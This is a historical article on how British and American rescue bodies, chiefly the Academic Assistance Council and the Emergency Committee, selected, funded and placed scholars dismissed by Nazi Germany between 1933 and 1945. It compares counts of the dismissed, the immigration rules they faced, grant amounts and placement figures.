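# How rescue organizations selected, funded and placed scholars driven from Nazi Germany, 1933–1945

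## The dismissals and the barriers to leaving

Between 1933 and 1945 a few private committees and foundations, most of them British or American, looked for work abroad for academics whom the Nazi government had driven from their posts. Historians call these academics displaced scholars; contemporaries also wrote of "deposed" or "refugee" scholars. Most were Jewish or had a Jewish parent or grandparent. Before 1933 German universities, especially Berlin and Göttingen, had ranked among the best in the world in many subjects. Those who lost their posts included the physicist Max Born, the mathematician Emmy Noether and hundreds of others unknown outside their fields.

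### The law and its exemptions

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 7 April, a week after a nationwide boycott of Jewish businesses, his government issued the *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933), or Civil Service Law. German universities were state institutions and their professors were state officials, so the law applied to them. Section 3 ordered the retirement of officials "not of Aryan descent". Section 4 allowed the dismissal of officials whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty to the new state.

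A regulation four days later defined "Aryan". One Jewish grandparent was enough to disqualify an official, so baptized Christians with Jewish ancestry lost their posts too. The Jewish Virtual Library's text of the *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans* (1933) required most officials to prove their descent or their right to an exemption. On 6 May the *Third Ordinance to Implement the Law* (1933) expressly named university teachers and revoked the teaching license of every professor or private lecturer (a qualified scholar without a salaried chair) whom the law removed. The financial terms were worst for the young, because Section 8, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933), denied a pension to anyone with less than ten years' service.

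At first, Section 3 of the law did not apply to officials who had held office since 1 August 1914, fought at the front in the First World War, or lost a father or son in it. Front service was the exemption that mattered in practice, according to *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024), an economic study that reconstructed the careers of the dismissed Jewish academics one by one. Few of these academics had been in state service as early as 1914. The officials who applied the rule read it narrowly. A man had to have faced enemy fire, and a doctor who had spent the war in a field hospital did not qualify. Some who did qualify left anyway. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, could have kept his chair but resigned in protest ten days after the law appeared.

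The war-service exemption did not always protect Jewish professors, even while it lasted. Ministries could still remove them under section 6 of the law, which let them retire any official "in the interest of the service", according to *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945* (Grüttner and Kinas 2007), a count based on university and ministry files.

The exemptions ended in 1935. The Reich Citizenship Law, one of the Nuremberg Laws of 15 September, confined public office to citizens "of German or kindred blood". Its first regulation, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *The Reich Citizenship Law of September 15, 1935* (1935), retired the remaining Jewish officials as of 31 December. Front veterans received a full pension. The new definition of a Jew was narrower than the old one and generally required three Jewish grandparents, so a few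 people who had kept their posts through the first purge despite having one or two Jewish grandparents also kept them through this one.

The regime next turned to officials with Jewish spouses. Late in 1936 the government forbade them to fly the national flag, and in April 1937 the Interior Ministry concluded that people who could not fly the flag should not be officials. That August it extended the order to officials with two Jewish grandparents. Grüttner and Kinas estimate that by 1939 only about four dozen academics whom the regime objected to on racial grounds still had their posts. One was Friedrich Tobler, a botanist in Dresden with a Jewish wife and useful expertise in industrial fibers. The Nazi governor of Saxony pursued him for years and finally removed him on 8 March 1945, two months before the Red Army arrived.

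Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and applied its dismissal laws there at once. The University of Vienna lost 45 percent of its teaching staff, a larger share than any university in Germany. Emigration remained legal throughout the 1930s, and most of the scholars left in those years. War began in September 1939. American consulates in German-occupied territory closed in July 1941, and that October the regime forbade Jews to leave and began deporting them systematically to the death camps.

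A large group of scholars needed help finding posts in 1933, and each new decree or annexation produced another.

### Counting the displaced

Becker and colleagues list 1,370 dismissed academics with at least one Jewish grandparent, and could trace 1,327 of them closely enough to analyze. Their average age in 1933 was 44, and only 4 percent were women. More than three-quarters were married, with about one child on average. About 77 percent lost their posts in 1933 or 1934, and the rest later. The group includes people like Franck, who resigned before they were dismissed. Just over half of the whole group had left Germany by January 1935.

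The dismissed scholars were mostly middle-aged and settled, with families to support. Most could manage a foreign language, but only 6 percent had worked abroad before 1933.

Other counts give different totals, mainly because they count different people.

| Source | Who it includes | Where | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Academics with at least one Jewish grandparent | Universities, technical universities and research institutes | 1,370 |
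| Grüttner and Kinas | University teachers dismissed or forced out for any political or racial reason | 23 universities | About 1,145 |
| Grüttner's later database | University teachers affected by the dismissals, for any reason | 23 universities | 1,300 |
| *List of Displaced German Scholars* (1936) | Names that relief workers gathered at the time | 60 disciplines | 1,639 |

The second figure is an extrapolation. Grüttner and Kinas had reliable records for 15 universities, where they found 901 dismissals, or about a fifth of the teaching staff. Edward Hartshorne, an American sociologist, had counted 739 at the same universities up to 1936, so they scaled up his national total by the same proportion. Hartshorne also arrived at 1,145, but for all types of institution and only to April 1936. Grüttner's later *Vertreibungen aus den deutschen Universitäten im Nationalsozialismus* (De Gruyter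 Brill, 2024) replaced the extrapolation with biographies from all 23 universities, so its 1,300 is probably the better number for universities alone.

The 1936 list is the least reliable count, but it was the one the rescuers had. Its compilers relied partly on hearsay, and Grüttner and Kinas found several professors in it who had never lost their jobs. It also left out some scholars who had died before it was published.

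Historians disagree about why scholars were dismissed as well as how many were. Michael Cox, in a history of the British rescue effort, writes that most of those dismissed by the autumn of 1933 lost their posts for their political beliefs. The 901 cases that Grüttner and Kinas examined don't support that for the period as a whole. In 72 percent, the regime classed the scholar as Jewish or "non-Aryan", and in another 9 percent it classed the scholar's spouse that way. The remaining fifth included Social Democrats, dissident clergy, liberals, conservatives and gay men.

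The losses were very uneven. Frankfurt and Berlin each lost more than a third of their teachers, while Tübingen lost eight people, 4 percent of its staff. Women made up barely 1 percent of university teachers. In the records for 19 universities, 23 of the 60 women lost their posts, roughly twice the rate for the staff as a whole.

All these figures probably understate how many people needed help. Grüttner and Kinas left out assistants who had not yet earned the *Habilitation*, the postdoctoral qualification for university teaching, because the records were too sparse. Becker and colleagues did not cover scholars working in Austria. The most junior researchers, who had the least claim to a pension, are also the hardest to find in the archives.

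### Too few posts

The dismissed scholars were seeking work during the Great Depression, when universities abroad had little money for new appointments and plenty of their own graduates looking for jobs. According to the Botstiber Institute's *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis, 1933-36*, American organizers proposed "honorary chairs" in May 1933. These would last two or three years and be paid for entirely from outside the university, so that unemployed American professors would not resent the newcomers.

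Outside money removed the objection about cost, but not prejudice or the worry about what would happen when the grant ran out. Laurel Leff, who wrote *Well Worth Saving*, a book on the scholars whom the United States turned away, told Inside Higher Ed that some American universities refused to hire Jews at all and that many departments would accept only one. She also said universities feared that young refugees would compete with young Americans and that older ones would soon need a pension. Neither fear applied to a 44-year-old with an international reputation, but many of the displaced scholars were much younger or older than the average.

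In Britain the professions were often harder to enter than the universities. According to Cox, nearly a third of the academics dismissed in the first wave came from medicine, more than from any other field. British doctors kept most refugee colleagues out of practice until the war, so a displaced professor of medicine could less easily turn to medical practice if no university would take him.

### Getting in

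A scholar who found a post abroad still needed permission to enter the country. The United States had no refugee policy in these years, only an immigration policy under the *Immigration Act of 1924*, which gave each country an annual quota of visas. From the late 1920s, the quotas divided roughly 150,000 visas a year according to the national origins of the American population, with a minimum of 100 per country. Germany's quota was 25,957, or 27,370 after the Roosevelt administration merged it with Austria's in 1938, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Immigration to the United States 1933–41*.

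The United States assigned immigrants to national quotas by country of birth, not citizenship. This mattered for academics because 19 percent of those whom Becker and colleagues traced came from outside Germany. A Hungarian-born physicist who had spent his career in Berlin had to wait for a place in Hungary's small quota, and by 1939 the wait for a new applicant was nearly forty years.

For most of the 1930s the German quota was not full. Consuls were the tighter limit, because they could refuse anyone "likely to become a public charge", so most applicants had to find an American sponsor with enough money to guarantee their upkeep. In the quota year 1939, Germans used their whole allocation for the first time since 1930. By June 1939 the waiting list had reached 309,782 names, more than eleven years' worth of visas.

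Section 4(d) of the act also created a non-quota visa, which had no numerical limit, for ministers of religion and for professors at a college, academy, seminary or university. Applicants had to have practiced that vocation continuously for at least two years immediately before applying, and had to be coming to the United States solely to continue it. An applicant's wife and unmarried children under 18 could come on the same terms, but the clause did not mention husbands.

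The visa provision for professors was generous on paper, but Congress had written it for professors who were changing jobs, and the State Department applied it to scholars who had been dismissed. A scholar dismissed in the spring of 1933 who was still searching in 1935 no longer had the required two continuous years of teaching. On that reading, front veterans had more time to qualify, because the exemptions had kept them in their posts until the end of 1935. Leff adds that officials demanded classroom teaching on both sides of the Atlantic, which ruled out librarians and pure researchers, and insisted on an American appointment of at least one year and sometimes two. They issued only 944 of these visas to professors between 1933 and 1941.

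Britain had no quotas, and until 1938 it did not require Germans to have a visa. Under the rules that the Home Secretary, John Gilmour, set out in Hansard (1933), a foreigner had to show the immigration officer at the port that he could support himself and his dependents. If he wanted a job, his employer had to have obtained a permit for him from the Ministry of Labour. The officer could also limit the length of his stay. With unemployment high, the ministry rarely granted such permits between the wars, according to a legal history, *The Aliens Order 1920*. Hansard (1936) nevertheless records 11,436 Germans, including dependents, who entered on permits in 1933–35, though a large share of the permits were for short-term jobs.

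On 12 April 1933, five days after the Civil Service Law, the British Cabinet discussed refugees from Germany. The extract from this discussion in *Frank Foley*, a collection of British archive documents, shows that the government was reluctant to admit large numbers but willing to encourage "prominent Jews" who "had achieved distinction". In April 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, Britain added a visa requirement.

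German policy made both countries' financial tests harder to pass, because even a professor with savings could arrive with almost no money. An earlier government had introduced the Reich Flight Tax, a levy on emigrants' wealth, in 1931 to stop capital leaving the country. The Nazis used it to confiscate Jewish property, and currency controls kept emigrants from taking much of what remained. A newspaper report preserved in Papers Past said that in July 1933 Germany stopped emigrants from transferring money abroad, which left about 1,500 Jewish refugees in Britain penniless. A Jewish relief committee had to promise the British government that none of them would become a public expense.

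A funded post could give a scholar an income, an employer to apply for his British permit, or the appointment he needed for an American non-quota visa. A small organization that could pay part of a salary therefore had some influence over who got across a border, even though it had no say in immigration law.

Three organizations did most of this work. William Beveridge of the London School of Economics and a group of eminent British academics launched the Academic Assistance Council in May 1933. It raised money for displaced scholars and tracked who needed a post and where one might exist. The Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars, formed in the United States that spring, helped American colleges and universities pay the scholars they agreed to take. The Rockefeller Foundation, already a major funder of research in Europe and America, opened a special fund for deposed scholars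 in May 1933 and began a second program in 1940 to bring endangered scholars out of wartime Europe.

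## The Academic Assistance Council in Britain

### How it began

In the spring of 1933 William Beveridge was in Vienna, working on a study of prices with Lionel Robbins, his colleague at the London School of Economics (LSE). The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises came into their hotel with a newspaper listing professors whom the German government was dismissing. The Council began there, according to Beveridge's account, which Cox retells. Beveridge's account omits Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just got out of Berlin and was staying in the same hotel. The Jewish Chronicle's *Esther Simpson the unknown heroine* credits Szilard with prompting Beveridge to act, while Cox thinks Beveridge needed no persuading. Szilard followed Beveridge to London and worked for a while from the Council's office, though he never quite belonged to the Council.

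In a note of April 1933, now filed with the founding statement of the Academic Assistance Council (1933), Szilard proposed an international institute whose members would work as guests of existing universities and laboratories. It would support 130 to 200 scholars for at least three years, pay them according to their old academic rank, and spend nothing on buildings. He particularly wanted young researchers in it, because election would give standing to people who had no reputation yet. In *Nazi persecution* (Kohn, 2009), a published lecture on the Council's early years, the pharmacologist Ralph Kohn says that Szilard wanted a "University in Exile" and that Beveridge thought it more practical to place people in existing universities. Szilard's note makes this contrast less clear, because Beveridge's Council also relied on guest places. But the Council was British, had far less money than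 Szilard's plan required, and came to favor people who were already well known.

The first money came from LSE. On 17 May its professors approved a scheme to give about 3 percent of their own salaries, with readers giving 2 percent and lecturers 1 percent. They hoped to raise £1,000 a year for three years. Contributions were voluntary and confidential, since two people on the same salary could have very different obligations at home.

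The committee behind the scheme reasoned that LSE could use its own budget to invite a few professors of international reputation, because they would teach graduate students better than anyone else available. LSE couldn't do the same for junior scholars, many of them in worse immediate trouble, without damaging the prospects of young British academics. The committee concluded that help for everyone else had to come from money given for that purpose. The Council followed the same rule. In *The Wandering Scholars* (1934), an article for *The Times*, Rutherford wrote that only funds not otherwise available to British universities would avoid harming their teachers' economic interests and keep the teachers' sympathy.

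Beveridge discussed the plan with Ernest Rutherford and others in Cambridge during a weekend in May. Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory there and was the most famous scientist in Britain, agreed to be president of the Council against the advice of his wife and his doctor. A. V. Hill, a physiologist with a Nobel Prize, became vice-president. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, lent the Council two attic rooms.

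Forty-one people signed the founding statement of 22 May, which the newspapers printed two days later. They included the economist John Maynard Keynes, the poet A. E. Housman and the physicist J. J. Thomson. The signatories undertook to raise a fund, mainly to support displaced teachers and researchers and find them the chance to work, and to run a clearing house that would put scholars in touch with universities and with relief bodies in other countries. They didn't promise any number of grants or posts, and they warned that without large outside funds only a small fraction of the dismissed could expect effective help. The offer covered academics of any country who could not work there because of their religion, politics or race.

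### The decision not to protest

The signatories also wrote that their action implied "no unfriendly feelings to the people of any country" and that the issue was "not a Jewish one alone". Beveridge and Hill had wanted to criticize the German government openly. According to Kohn, more cautious colleagues, including Rutherford, talked them out of it.

The founders had practical reasons for wanting the Council to look neutral. If Germany put it on its list of banned organizations, most of the people the Council wanted to help could no longer legally write to it, because they were German citizens. The founders also feared that enemies would call it a Jewish pressure group and that this would stir up antisemitism in Britain. An early English draft in Szilard's papers adds that a scientist with relatives in Germany was safer if the body supporting him looked neutral.

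The Council was very careful not to appear Jewish or political. The Royal Society advised it against having Jewish members on its executive committee. In October 1933, Albert Einstein spoke at the Royal Albert Hall to raise money for the Council and three other refugee organizations. He told an audience of 10,000 about threats to freedom without naming Germany.

One objection is that the statement, though literally true, played down what was happening. *Science in Exile* (Brinson, 2006), a study of refugees at Imperial College London, estimates that about 90 percent of the exiled academics had lost their posts on racial grounds. Neutrality also made it easier for British academics to carry on as before. The University of London's *Herr Professor and other academic refugees from the Nazis* describes scholars who condemned racial persecution but kept working with German colleagues who were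 adopting Nazi ideas, in many cases until the pogrom of November 1938.

Despite the Council's caution, one member of the House of Lords answered a fundraising letter from Rutherford by calling it "an act of treachery" to spend a penny on bringing exiles into Britain.

The organization's claim to be non-political did help win over people who were undecided. In October 1938 Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College, refused to join a fundraising committee because he was "not altogether happy" about the organization's activities. Hill immediately wrote back to ask whether Tizard was confusing it with some Communist body. Within a month Tizard had joined. Brinson thinks he was persuaded by the aim of salvaging "first class work and first class workers", the short-term nature of the help, and Hill's apparent assurance that the organization was not political. A large share of Tizard's senior staff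 then offered their support.

By 1936 the Council's leaders had become less cautious in public. That year the University of Heidelberg invited foreign universities to its 550th anniversary, which the Nazi government was using for propaganda. Beveridge and Hill backed a public campaign to refuse the invitation, and every British university stayed away. In a history of the organization up to the war, Zimmerman (2006) credits it with raising political awareness among British scientists.

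### What happened to an application

An application usually began with a letter. In August 1933 Alfred Storch, a psychiatrist on a nine-month fellowship in Switzerland, wrote to ask if he could work in an English hospital. By late summer the Council had received hundreds of such requests, some from people who had not yet lost their jobs. *Reason for Dismissal? — Jewish Faith* (Loewenau, 2017), a study of the files of German-speaking neurologists, psychiatrists and psychologists, gives the clearest account of the next steps.

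Applicants filled in a four-page questionnaire. On the first page they gave their name, age, nationality, specialty and the names of people who would vouch for their work. It helped if these referees were famous, or if the applicant had contacts in Britain or the United States. On the second page applicants gave the date and reason for their dismissal, any other income or pension, and any offer of a post abroad. Later questions covered religion, languages, marriage and children. Finally, applicants listed the countries where they would be willing to live and those they ruled out, such as tropical countries, the Soviet Union or South Africa. Single people were more willing to leave Europe, while those with families were reluctant to go to the colonies because they thought the climate would be too hard on their wives.

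The Council's staff kept a card index of applicants and required each one to supply several professional references and a list of publications. When the Council wanted its own opinion, it asked a British specialist to interview the applicant. Four members of Imperial College's staff volunteered to do this. One was the botanist R. J. Tabor, who sat on the Council's executive for the Association of University Teachers. The association worried that refugees would compete with its members for jobs, and Tabor spoke up for the Council at the association's conferences every year.

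The Council selected scholars mainly for academic excellence, according to Nossum (2013), in *The Society for the Protection of Science and Learning as a patron*, a conference paper on refugee mathematicians. According to the University of London's account, the Council gave grants only to those with the best chance of finding a job, which meant established scholars with an international reputation who were neither too young and inexperienced nor too old. The Council told others to look for work in industry or consider teaching posts.

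These criteria were less harsh in 1933 than they look now. Hill wrote to Beveridge in 1934 that the dismissed academics would not perish as human beings but would be lost as scholars, because they would have to earn a living some other way. If that was the danger, it made sense to spend the money on people who could still have a career.

But the Council also collected details of income and family to judge how urgent each case was, and Loewenau found that it gave more weight to urgency as demand grew. These aims conflicted, because the people with the poorest job prospects were often in the most trouble. Max Schacherl, a Viennese neurologist, was about 62 when he applied in 1938. The organization turned him down because Britain limited the number of Austrians it would admit. He came anyway at his own expense and could not find paid work, which his case officer attributed to his age and poor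 English.

A strong reference did not guarantee a grant. The mineralogist Günther Nagelschmidt had a free place at Imperial College, and the head of its geology department told the Council that he was the only investigator he had met who could discuss the problem of clay minerals with him. Nagelschmidt received no money and had to leave the college, though he found work at an agricultural research station. Otto Kantorowicz, who worked on the electrical resistance of powdered metals, had the support of two Imperial professors but also received nothing, and he eventually designed exhibits for the Science Museum.

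Charlotte Kellner had more success with a weaker letter. A physicist from Berlin, she came to Imperial late in 1933 to continue her work on infrared spectroscopy. The college gave her a free place, and she lived on small grants from the Council, a Jewish relief committee and others. In December 1934 the physicist G. P. Thomson told the Council that her work was of high quality. He added that she would probably never get a British university post, and that it would not be "especially desirable" for her to get one when there were so many British candidates.

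By 1936 she seemed to have run out of funders, and the Council, applying its criteria, urged her to become a translator, which would have meant leaving physics. A colleague, Herbert Dingle, then obtained a Rockefeller Foundation grant for her. Imperial employed her as a demonstrator from 1938 and made her a lecturer in 1945.

### The grants and who paid for them

In 1934 Rutherford gave the maintenance grants as £250 a year for a married scholar and £182 for a single one. Kohn gives the smaller grant as £180, probably a rounding. It came to exactly £3 10s a week, which Brinson calls the barest subsistence level. Brinson puts the two grants at about £10,000 and £7,250 in 2006 money.

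Some scholars received less, including Eugen Glückauf, a chemist who had been working at Imperial without pay. His grant of £120 a year allowed him to marry. He and his wife spent 15 shillings a week on a furnished room, 15 on food and 5 on his fares in winter; in summer he cycled. The Council also made loans. Gottfried Fraenkel, an insect physiologist with a wife and small child, borrowed £37 10s while Imperial spent eight months deciding whether to employ him. He repaid it promptly, and at the end of its letter of thanks the Council hoped he had now bought his piano.

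Loewenau describes the Council's grants as lasting one year, but the University of London says two. Rutherford's article probably explains the difference. He wanted to keep scholars in research for another two years while they looked for permanent posts, but warned that the Council could not afford to renew its first grants for a second year.

The Council had raised nearly £10,000 by August 1933, most of it from British academics. By the following May it had received £13,223, according to *Refugee Professors* (1934), a newspaper summary of its first annual report. Of this, £2,500 came from the Central British Fund for German Jewry, the main Jewish relief fund in Britain. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Scientist Exiles Held Valuable to All England* noted that the money was for both Jewish and non-Jewish scholars. Cambridge colleges gave more than £1,000. The Council had spent almost all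 its funds, and it warned that without more money its scholars would have to leave Britain, and that fewer countries were now open to them than when they had fled.

That first year's money paid for direct grants to only 49 scholars. The Council reported 178 displaced scholars in British universities, so 129 had no direct grant from it. Manchester raised its own fund for its 16 guests. Imperial Chemical Industries paid for about 20 chemists and physicists under a separate scheme, which the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann had arranged after traveling around Germany to recruit. Much of the benefit went to his own laboratory. Other scholars had a laboratory bench or a library desk but no income. When Rutherford wrote to vice-chancellors in the summer of 1933, most were willing to offer facilities but much less sure about money.

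The Council never had much money in reserve. By May 1935, an appeal to university teachers had raised enough for another twelve months' work, but banks and other financial institutions gave little. Even so, donors and universities contributed £100,000 between 1933 and 1939, according to *Our History*, published by Cara, the Council's present-day successor. At £250 a year for each married scholar, that would have paid for 400 one-year grants, before any office costs. The organization dealt with more than 2,000 people in that time, so most of the help it could offer had to be something other than a salary.

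### A permanent society

Beveridge had hoped in 1933 that the crisis would soon pass. In April 1936 Rutherford announced in the journal *Science* that the Council was now convinced that a permanent body was needed, because the "devastation of the German universities" was continuing. By then, according to the Botstiber Institute, the Council had placed more than 300 scholars. It became the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning (SPSL), which was to raise a fund for research fellowships. Rutherford's appeal, as reported by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, reserved these fellowships for the most distinguished refugees.

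Walter Adams and Esther Simpson did most of the daily work. Adams, a young history lecturer at University College London, gave up teaching to become the full-time general secretary. Szilard recruited Simpson, who joined as assistant secretary in July 1933. She came from a Jewish family in Leeds, had recently changed her surname from Sinovitch, had worked in Vienna and spoke fluent German. She wrote to the scholars, their wives, possible employers and the Home Office, and some of the correspondences lasted decades. Erwin Stengel, a Viennese psychiatrist, told her in 1956, when he finally got a chair at Sheffield, how often her letters had kept up his morale. Simpson retired in 1978.

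The society also tried to share the work. In November 1937 it met relief bodies and scientists from several countries in Oxford. They agreed to set up an international committee under the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, but the war ended the effort within three years.

Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938 brought a new wave of applicants. By 1939, according to figures from Adams that Brinson reproduces, the register held 1,370 scholars from Germany, 463 from Austria, 194 from Italy, 107 from Czechoslovakia, 78 from Spain and 14 from Hungary. Simpson began to discourage applicants. In November 1938 she told one Austrian that conditions were "very difficult indeed" and that he should write to any contacts he had in America without delay.

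Doctors were the hardest to place. The British Medical Association and the Medical Practitioners' Union pressed the Home Office to keep refugee physicians to a minimum, and in 1938, Loewenau reports, the Home Office limited Austrian physicians to fifty a year. Those admitted had to sit British examinations before they could practice. Requalifying took two years in England and one in Scotland, so many went to Edinburgh. The medical bodies' opposition came partly from fear of competition. Loewenau, following the historian Paul Weindling, adds that a large number of doctors with Germany's standardized, research-based training threatened a comfortable and rather closed British profession.

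The SPSL could support a doctor's research but had no power to license him. The government did not recognize foreign qualifications until January 1941, when Britain needed doctors for the war and it did so through a temporary register. The register came late for people like Schacherl, who wrote to Simpson a year afterward that he was assisting another doctor for three-quarters of any fee he brought in, and that he hardly ever saw a patient.

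### Internment

When war broke out in September 1939, Germans and Austrians in Britain, including those who had fled the Nazis, became "enemy aliens". Tribunals examined more than 73,000 of them and left over 64,000 free of restrictions. In May and June 1940, as Germany overran western Europe, the government began interning them regardless of the tribunals' decisions. By July it held 27,200 people, and the SPSL had to secure the release of its own scholars.

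On 4 July 1940 the Home Secretary, John Anderson, said he would consider releasing people who were well disposed to Britain if the government department concerned told him that their release would help the war effort (Hansard, 1940). For each scholar, Simpson therefore looked for proof of loyalty and an employer who would swear that the work was nationally important. The scholar also had to be able to go on working outside the coastal and other areas from which the government had barred aliens.

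Not every employer would help. Stengel did research at the Bristol Mental Hospital until June 1940, when the city became a protected area and he had three days to leave. He went to Wales, where he was interned two weeks later. The hospital's superintendent told Simpson that he thought highly of Stengel's work but could not possibly call it of immediate national importance.

In August the Home Office set up a procedure for individual releases. Weindling's *Release of Aliens from Internment* describes how a Royal Society committee advised on each scientist's distinction and likely use to the war effort. Hill, by now both secretary of the Royal Society and a member of Parliament, argued for the internees in both places. One internee, the pharmacologist Heinz Schild, concluded that things could not be too serious after all when he learned that Parliament was discussing people like him in the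 middle of the war. The Royal Society's *Detained in Douglas* (2018) records that petitions for him from the Royal Society, University College London and the SPSL succeeded in January 1941.

Loewenau credits the SPSL with securing the release of about 500 scholars, around 60 of them neuroscientists. The second number is hard to reconcile with her own list of interned neuroscientists, which has seven names. Many of the 500 might also have been released without the SPSL's help. Criticism of internment grew after a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star*, a ship carrying internees to Canada, on 2 July and hundreds of them drowned. By the end of the year the government had released 9,816 internees of all kinds. The SPSL's petitions probably got some scholars released sooner.

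In November 1940 Simpson told Stengel, who had just been released from internment, that very many of her released scientists had no post to return to.

### How many it helped

Estimates of how many people the Council helped range from a few hundred to 2,000. They combine different kinds of help and often include people helped by other organizations.

Newspapers covering the first annual report said the Council had "found places" for 389 scholars, 178 in Britain and 211 abroad. Rutherford was more careful, writing that 389 of 1,202 displaced teachers "are known to have found even temporary places". Some of these had found work themselves or been placed by others. The 33 in Turkey, for instance, owed their posts mainly to a group of German exiles based in Zurich.

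| Date | Scholars counted | Found a post | Permanent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1934 | 1,202 displaced from German universities | 389 | Few; most posts were temporary | Rutherford; *Refugee Professors* |
| End of 1936 | 1,639 displaced from German posts | 835 | 432 | Rockefeller Foundation's annual report |
| February 1939 | Not given | About 880 | About 550 | *The Spectator* |
| 1945 | More than 2,600 registered with the SPSL | 1,239 in Britain, the United States and Canada | Not given | Loewenau |

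The 1936 row, from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation*, covers all the relief bodies together and everyone who found work without them. About half of the displaced scholars had a post, and about a quarter had one that looked permanent. By early 1939 the permanent posts outnumbered the temporary ones. But The Spectator (1939) attributed those placements to the SPSL "and similar organisations with which it co-operates", so they are not the society's alone either. Cox's figure of at least 900 scholars aided before war broke out is so close to the 1939 total that it may come from the same shared count.

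"Aided" can also mean much less than "placed". It could cover a grant, a loan, an introduction, a letter to the Home Office or advice to try America. Cara's history says that some 2,000 people "were saved" in the early years, but the safer wording is in Cara's *22 May 1933* (2023), which says that 1,500 to 2,000 "were helped".

Studies of single disciplines can be more exact because a historian can follow each person. The SPSL's archive in Oxford has files on about 2,500 people, including almost a hundred mathematicians, whom Nossum has studied. About one in four of the mathematicians found temporary or permanent posts in British universities. Many of the rest reached the United States, most with help from the Emergency Committee there.

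Loewenau's group is about the same size, with 71 files in neurology and 40 in psychology. At least 55 percent of these scholars eventually found posts at American institutions. She also writes that the SPSL had directly or indirectly supported 80 scholars in these fields by 1937 and that 127 had permanent places a year later. The 127 can't be right for this group, which has only 111 files. Her American figure is more useful and fits what happened to the mathematicians, since many scholars in both groups went on from the SPSL to jobs in the United States.

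## The Emergency Committee in the United States

### Founders and donors

The Emergency Committee, the main American body that helped pay for such posts, began in New York in May 1933, the same month as Beveridge's Council. According to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, three New Yorkers, Alfred Cohn, Bernard Flexner and Fred Stein, took the idea to Stephen Duggan. Duggan directed the Institute of International Education, which arranged exchanges of students and professors, and his office already had a list of displaced Germans.

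Livingston Farrand, the president of Cornell University, became chairman, and Stein became treasurer. Duggan was secretary in title but ran the Committee in practice, and he succeeded Farrand as chairman when Farrand died in 1939. The first assistant secretary was Edward R. Murrow, a 25-year-old on Duggan's staff who later became famous for his radio reports from wartime London. Tufts University's *Murrow at IIE, 1932-1935* describes him looking for posts and money, interviewing candidates and negotiating with reluctant American consulates. He left for the broadcaster CBS in 1935. Betty Drury, who was assistant secretary from 1937 to 1944, wrote the Committee's history with Duggan, *The Rescue of Science and Learning* (1948). Historians take many of their figures from that book.

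The Committee relied entirely on private donations. Early supporters included the Rockefeller Foundation, the New York Foundation and the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, a relief organization. Murrow estimated that almost 98 percent of the money for salaries and stipends came from Jewish organizations and individuals. Saul Padover, reviewing Duggan and Drury's book in *Physics Today* in 1949, also wrote that the money came almost entirely from Jewish sources, and quoted their statement that the Committee never distinguished between Jewish and non-Jewish scholars. About half of the roughly 100 scholars it placed in Murrow's time were Jewish by religion. The Nazis dismissed people for their ancestry, so some of the others probably counted as Jews in Germany.

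Like their British counterparts, the organizers presented the dismissals as an attack on scholarship in general. Murrow didn't think American professors were convinced. In 1935 he complained of "the general indifference of the university world" (quoted in Ensley 2018, *Foreign Refugee Scholars at Wilson*). He wrote that people tended to see the matter as a Jewish problem, and he attributed this partly to antisemitism, which he thought was growing very rapidly in America.

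The Committee gave out over $1 million between 1933 and 1945, though the exact total is unknown, according to *A Temporary Haven* (Intrator, 2010), a study of refugee scholars who worked at the New York Public Library. Murrow remembered about $1.5 million in his two years alone, which is too high for the Committee's own grants. Even if all 100 scholars had received $2,000 in each of those years and another funder had matched every grant, the total would have been only $800,000.

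### How a college got a grant

Duggan explained the procedure to a meeting of American universities in 1936. The Committee did not initiate placements. When a scholar wrote to it, the staff told him to contact colleagues in his field, who then had to interest a university in him. A university that wanted him applied to the Committee for money. The Committee's executive committee decided on the application, and the grant went to the university, not to the scholar.

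The committee based its decision on the material in each candidate's file. According to the New York Public Library's guide to the records, the files contain curricula vitae, letters from colleagues, reports of interviews, and American academic officials' opinions of candidates' teaching and personality.

Duggan named two conditions: the scholar had to be outstanding, and the university had to give a "virtual assurance" that it would appoint him to its permanent staff after one year. The second condition reversed the May 1933 plan for short-term "honorary chairs". At the time of that plan, according to the Botstiber Institute, the Committee's leaders thought the crisis in Germany would probably be temporary. By 1936 this was much less likely, and a professor whose grant ran out would be unemployed in a foreign country. Intrator explains the second condition as a way to protect Americans from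 having to support refugees who lost their posts after arriving.

The first grants were about $2,000 a year, toward the lower end of average faculty salaries, and a scholar could usually expect no more than two years of support. Other funders, above all the Rockefeller Foundation, often matched or supplemented the grant. With two grants of that size, a university could employ a distinguished professor for a year at almost no cost to itself.

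Curt Sachs, a Berlin musicologist, came to New York on such an arrangement. The Rockefeller Foundation had been paying for his work at a Paris museum since 1934, and for 1937–38 the Foundation and the Committee each contributed $2,000. New York University, the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the New York Public Library were to share his services and raise the money to keep him. But the librarian who arranged this had already told a colleague at the university that conditions did not allow "any positive assurance" that he could be kept on.

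Two years later the university asked for more funding. Its chancellor warned the Rockefeller Foundation in March 1939 that without it the university would have to dismiss Sachs, and the funding continued. The Committee could hold a university to its promise only by refusing to renew the grant, and the scholar would then lose his income.

Sometimes a learned society started the process. In 1933 the officers of the American Academy for Jewish Research decided to sponsor fellowships for Jewish scholars who wanted to leave Germany, according to the academy's *Proposing a Plan*. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Academy Seeks Scholarship Fund for German Jews* reports that they planned seven fellowships of $2,500 each but had raised only a little over $1,500. The officers wanted to bring over Guido Kisch, a legal historian, and first asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support him.

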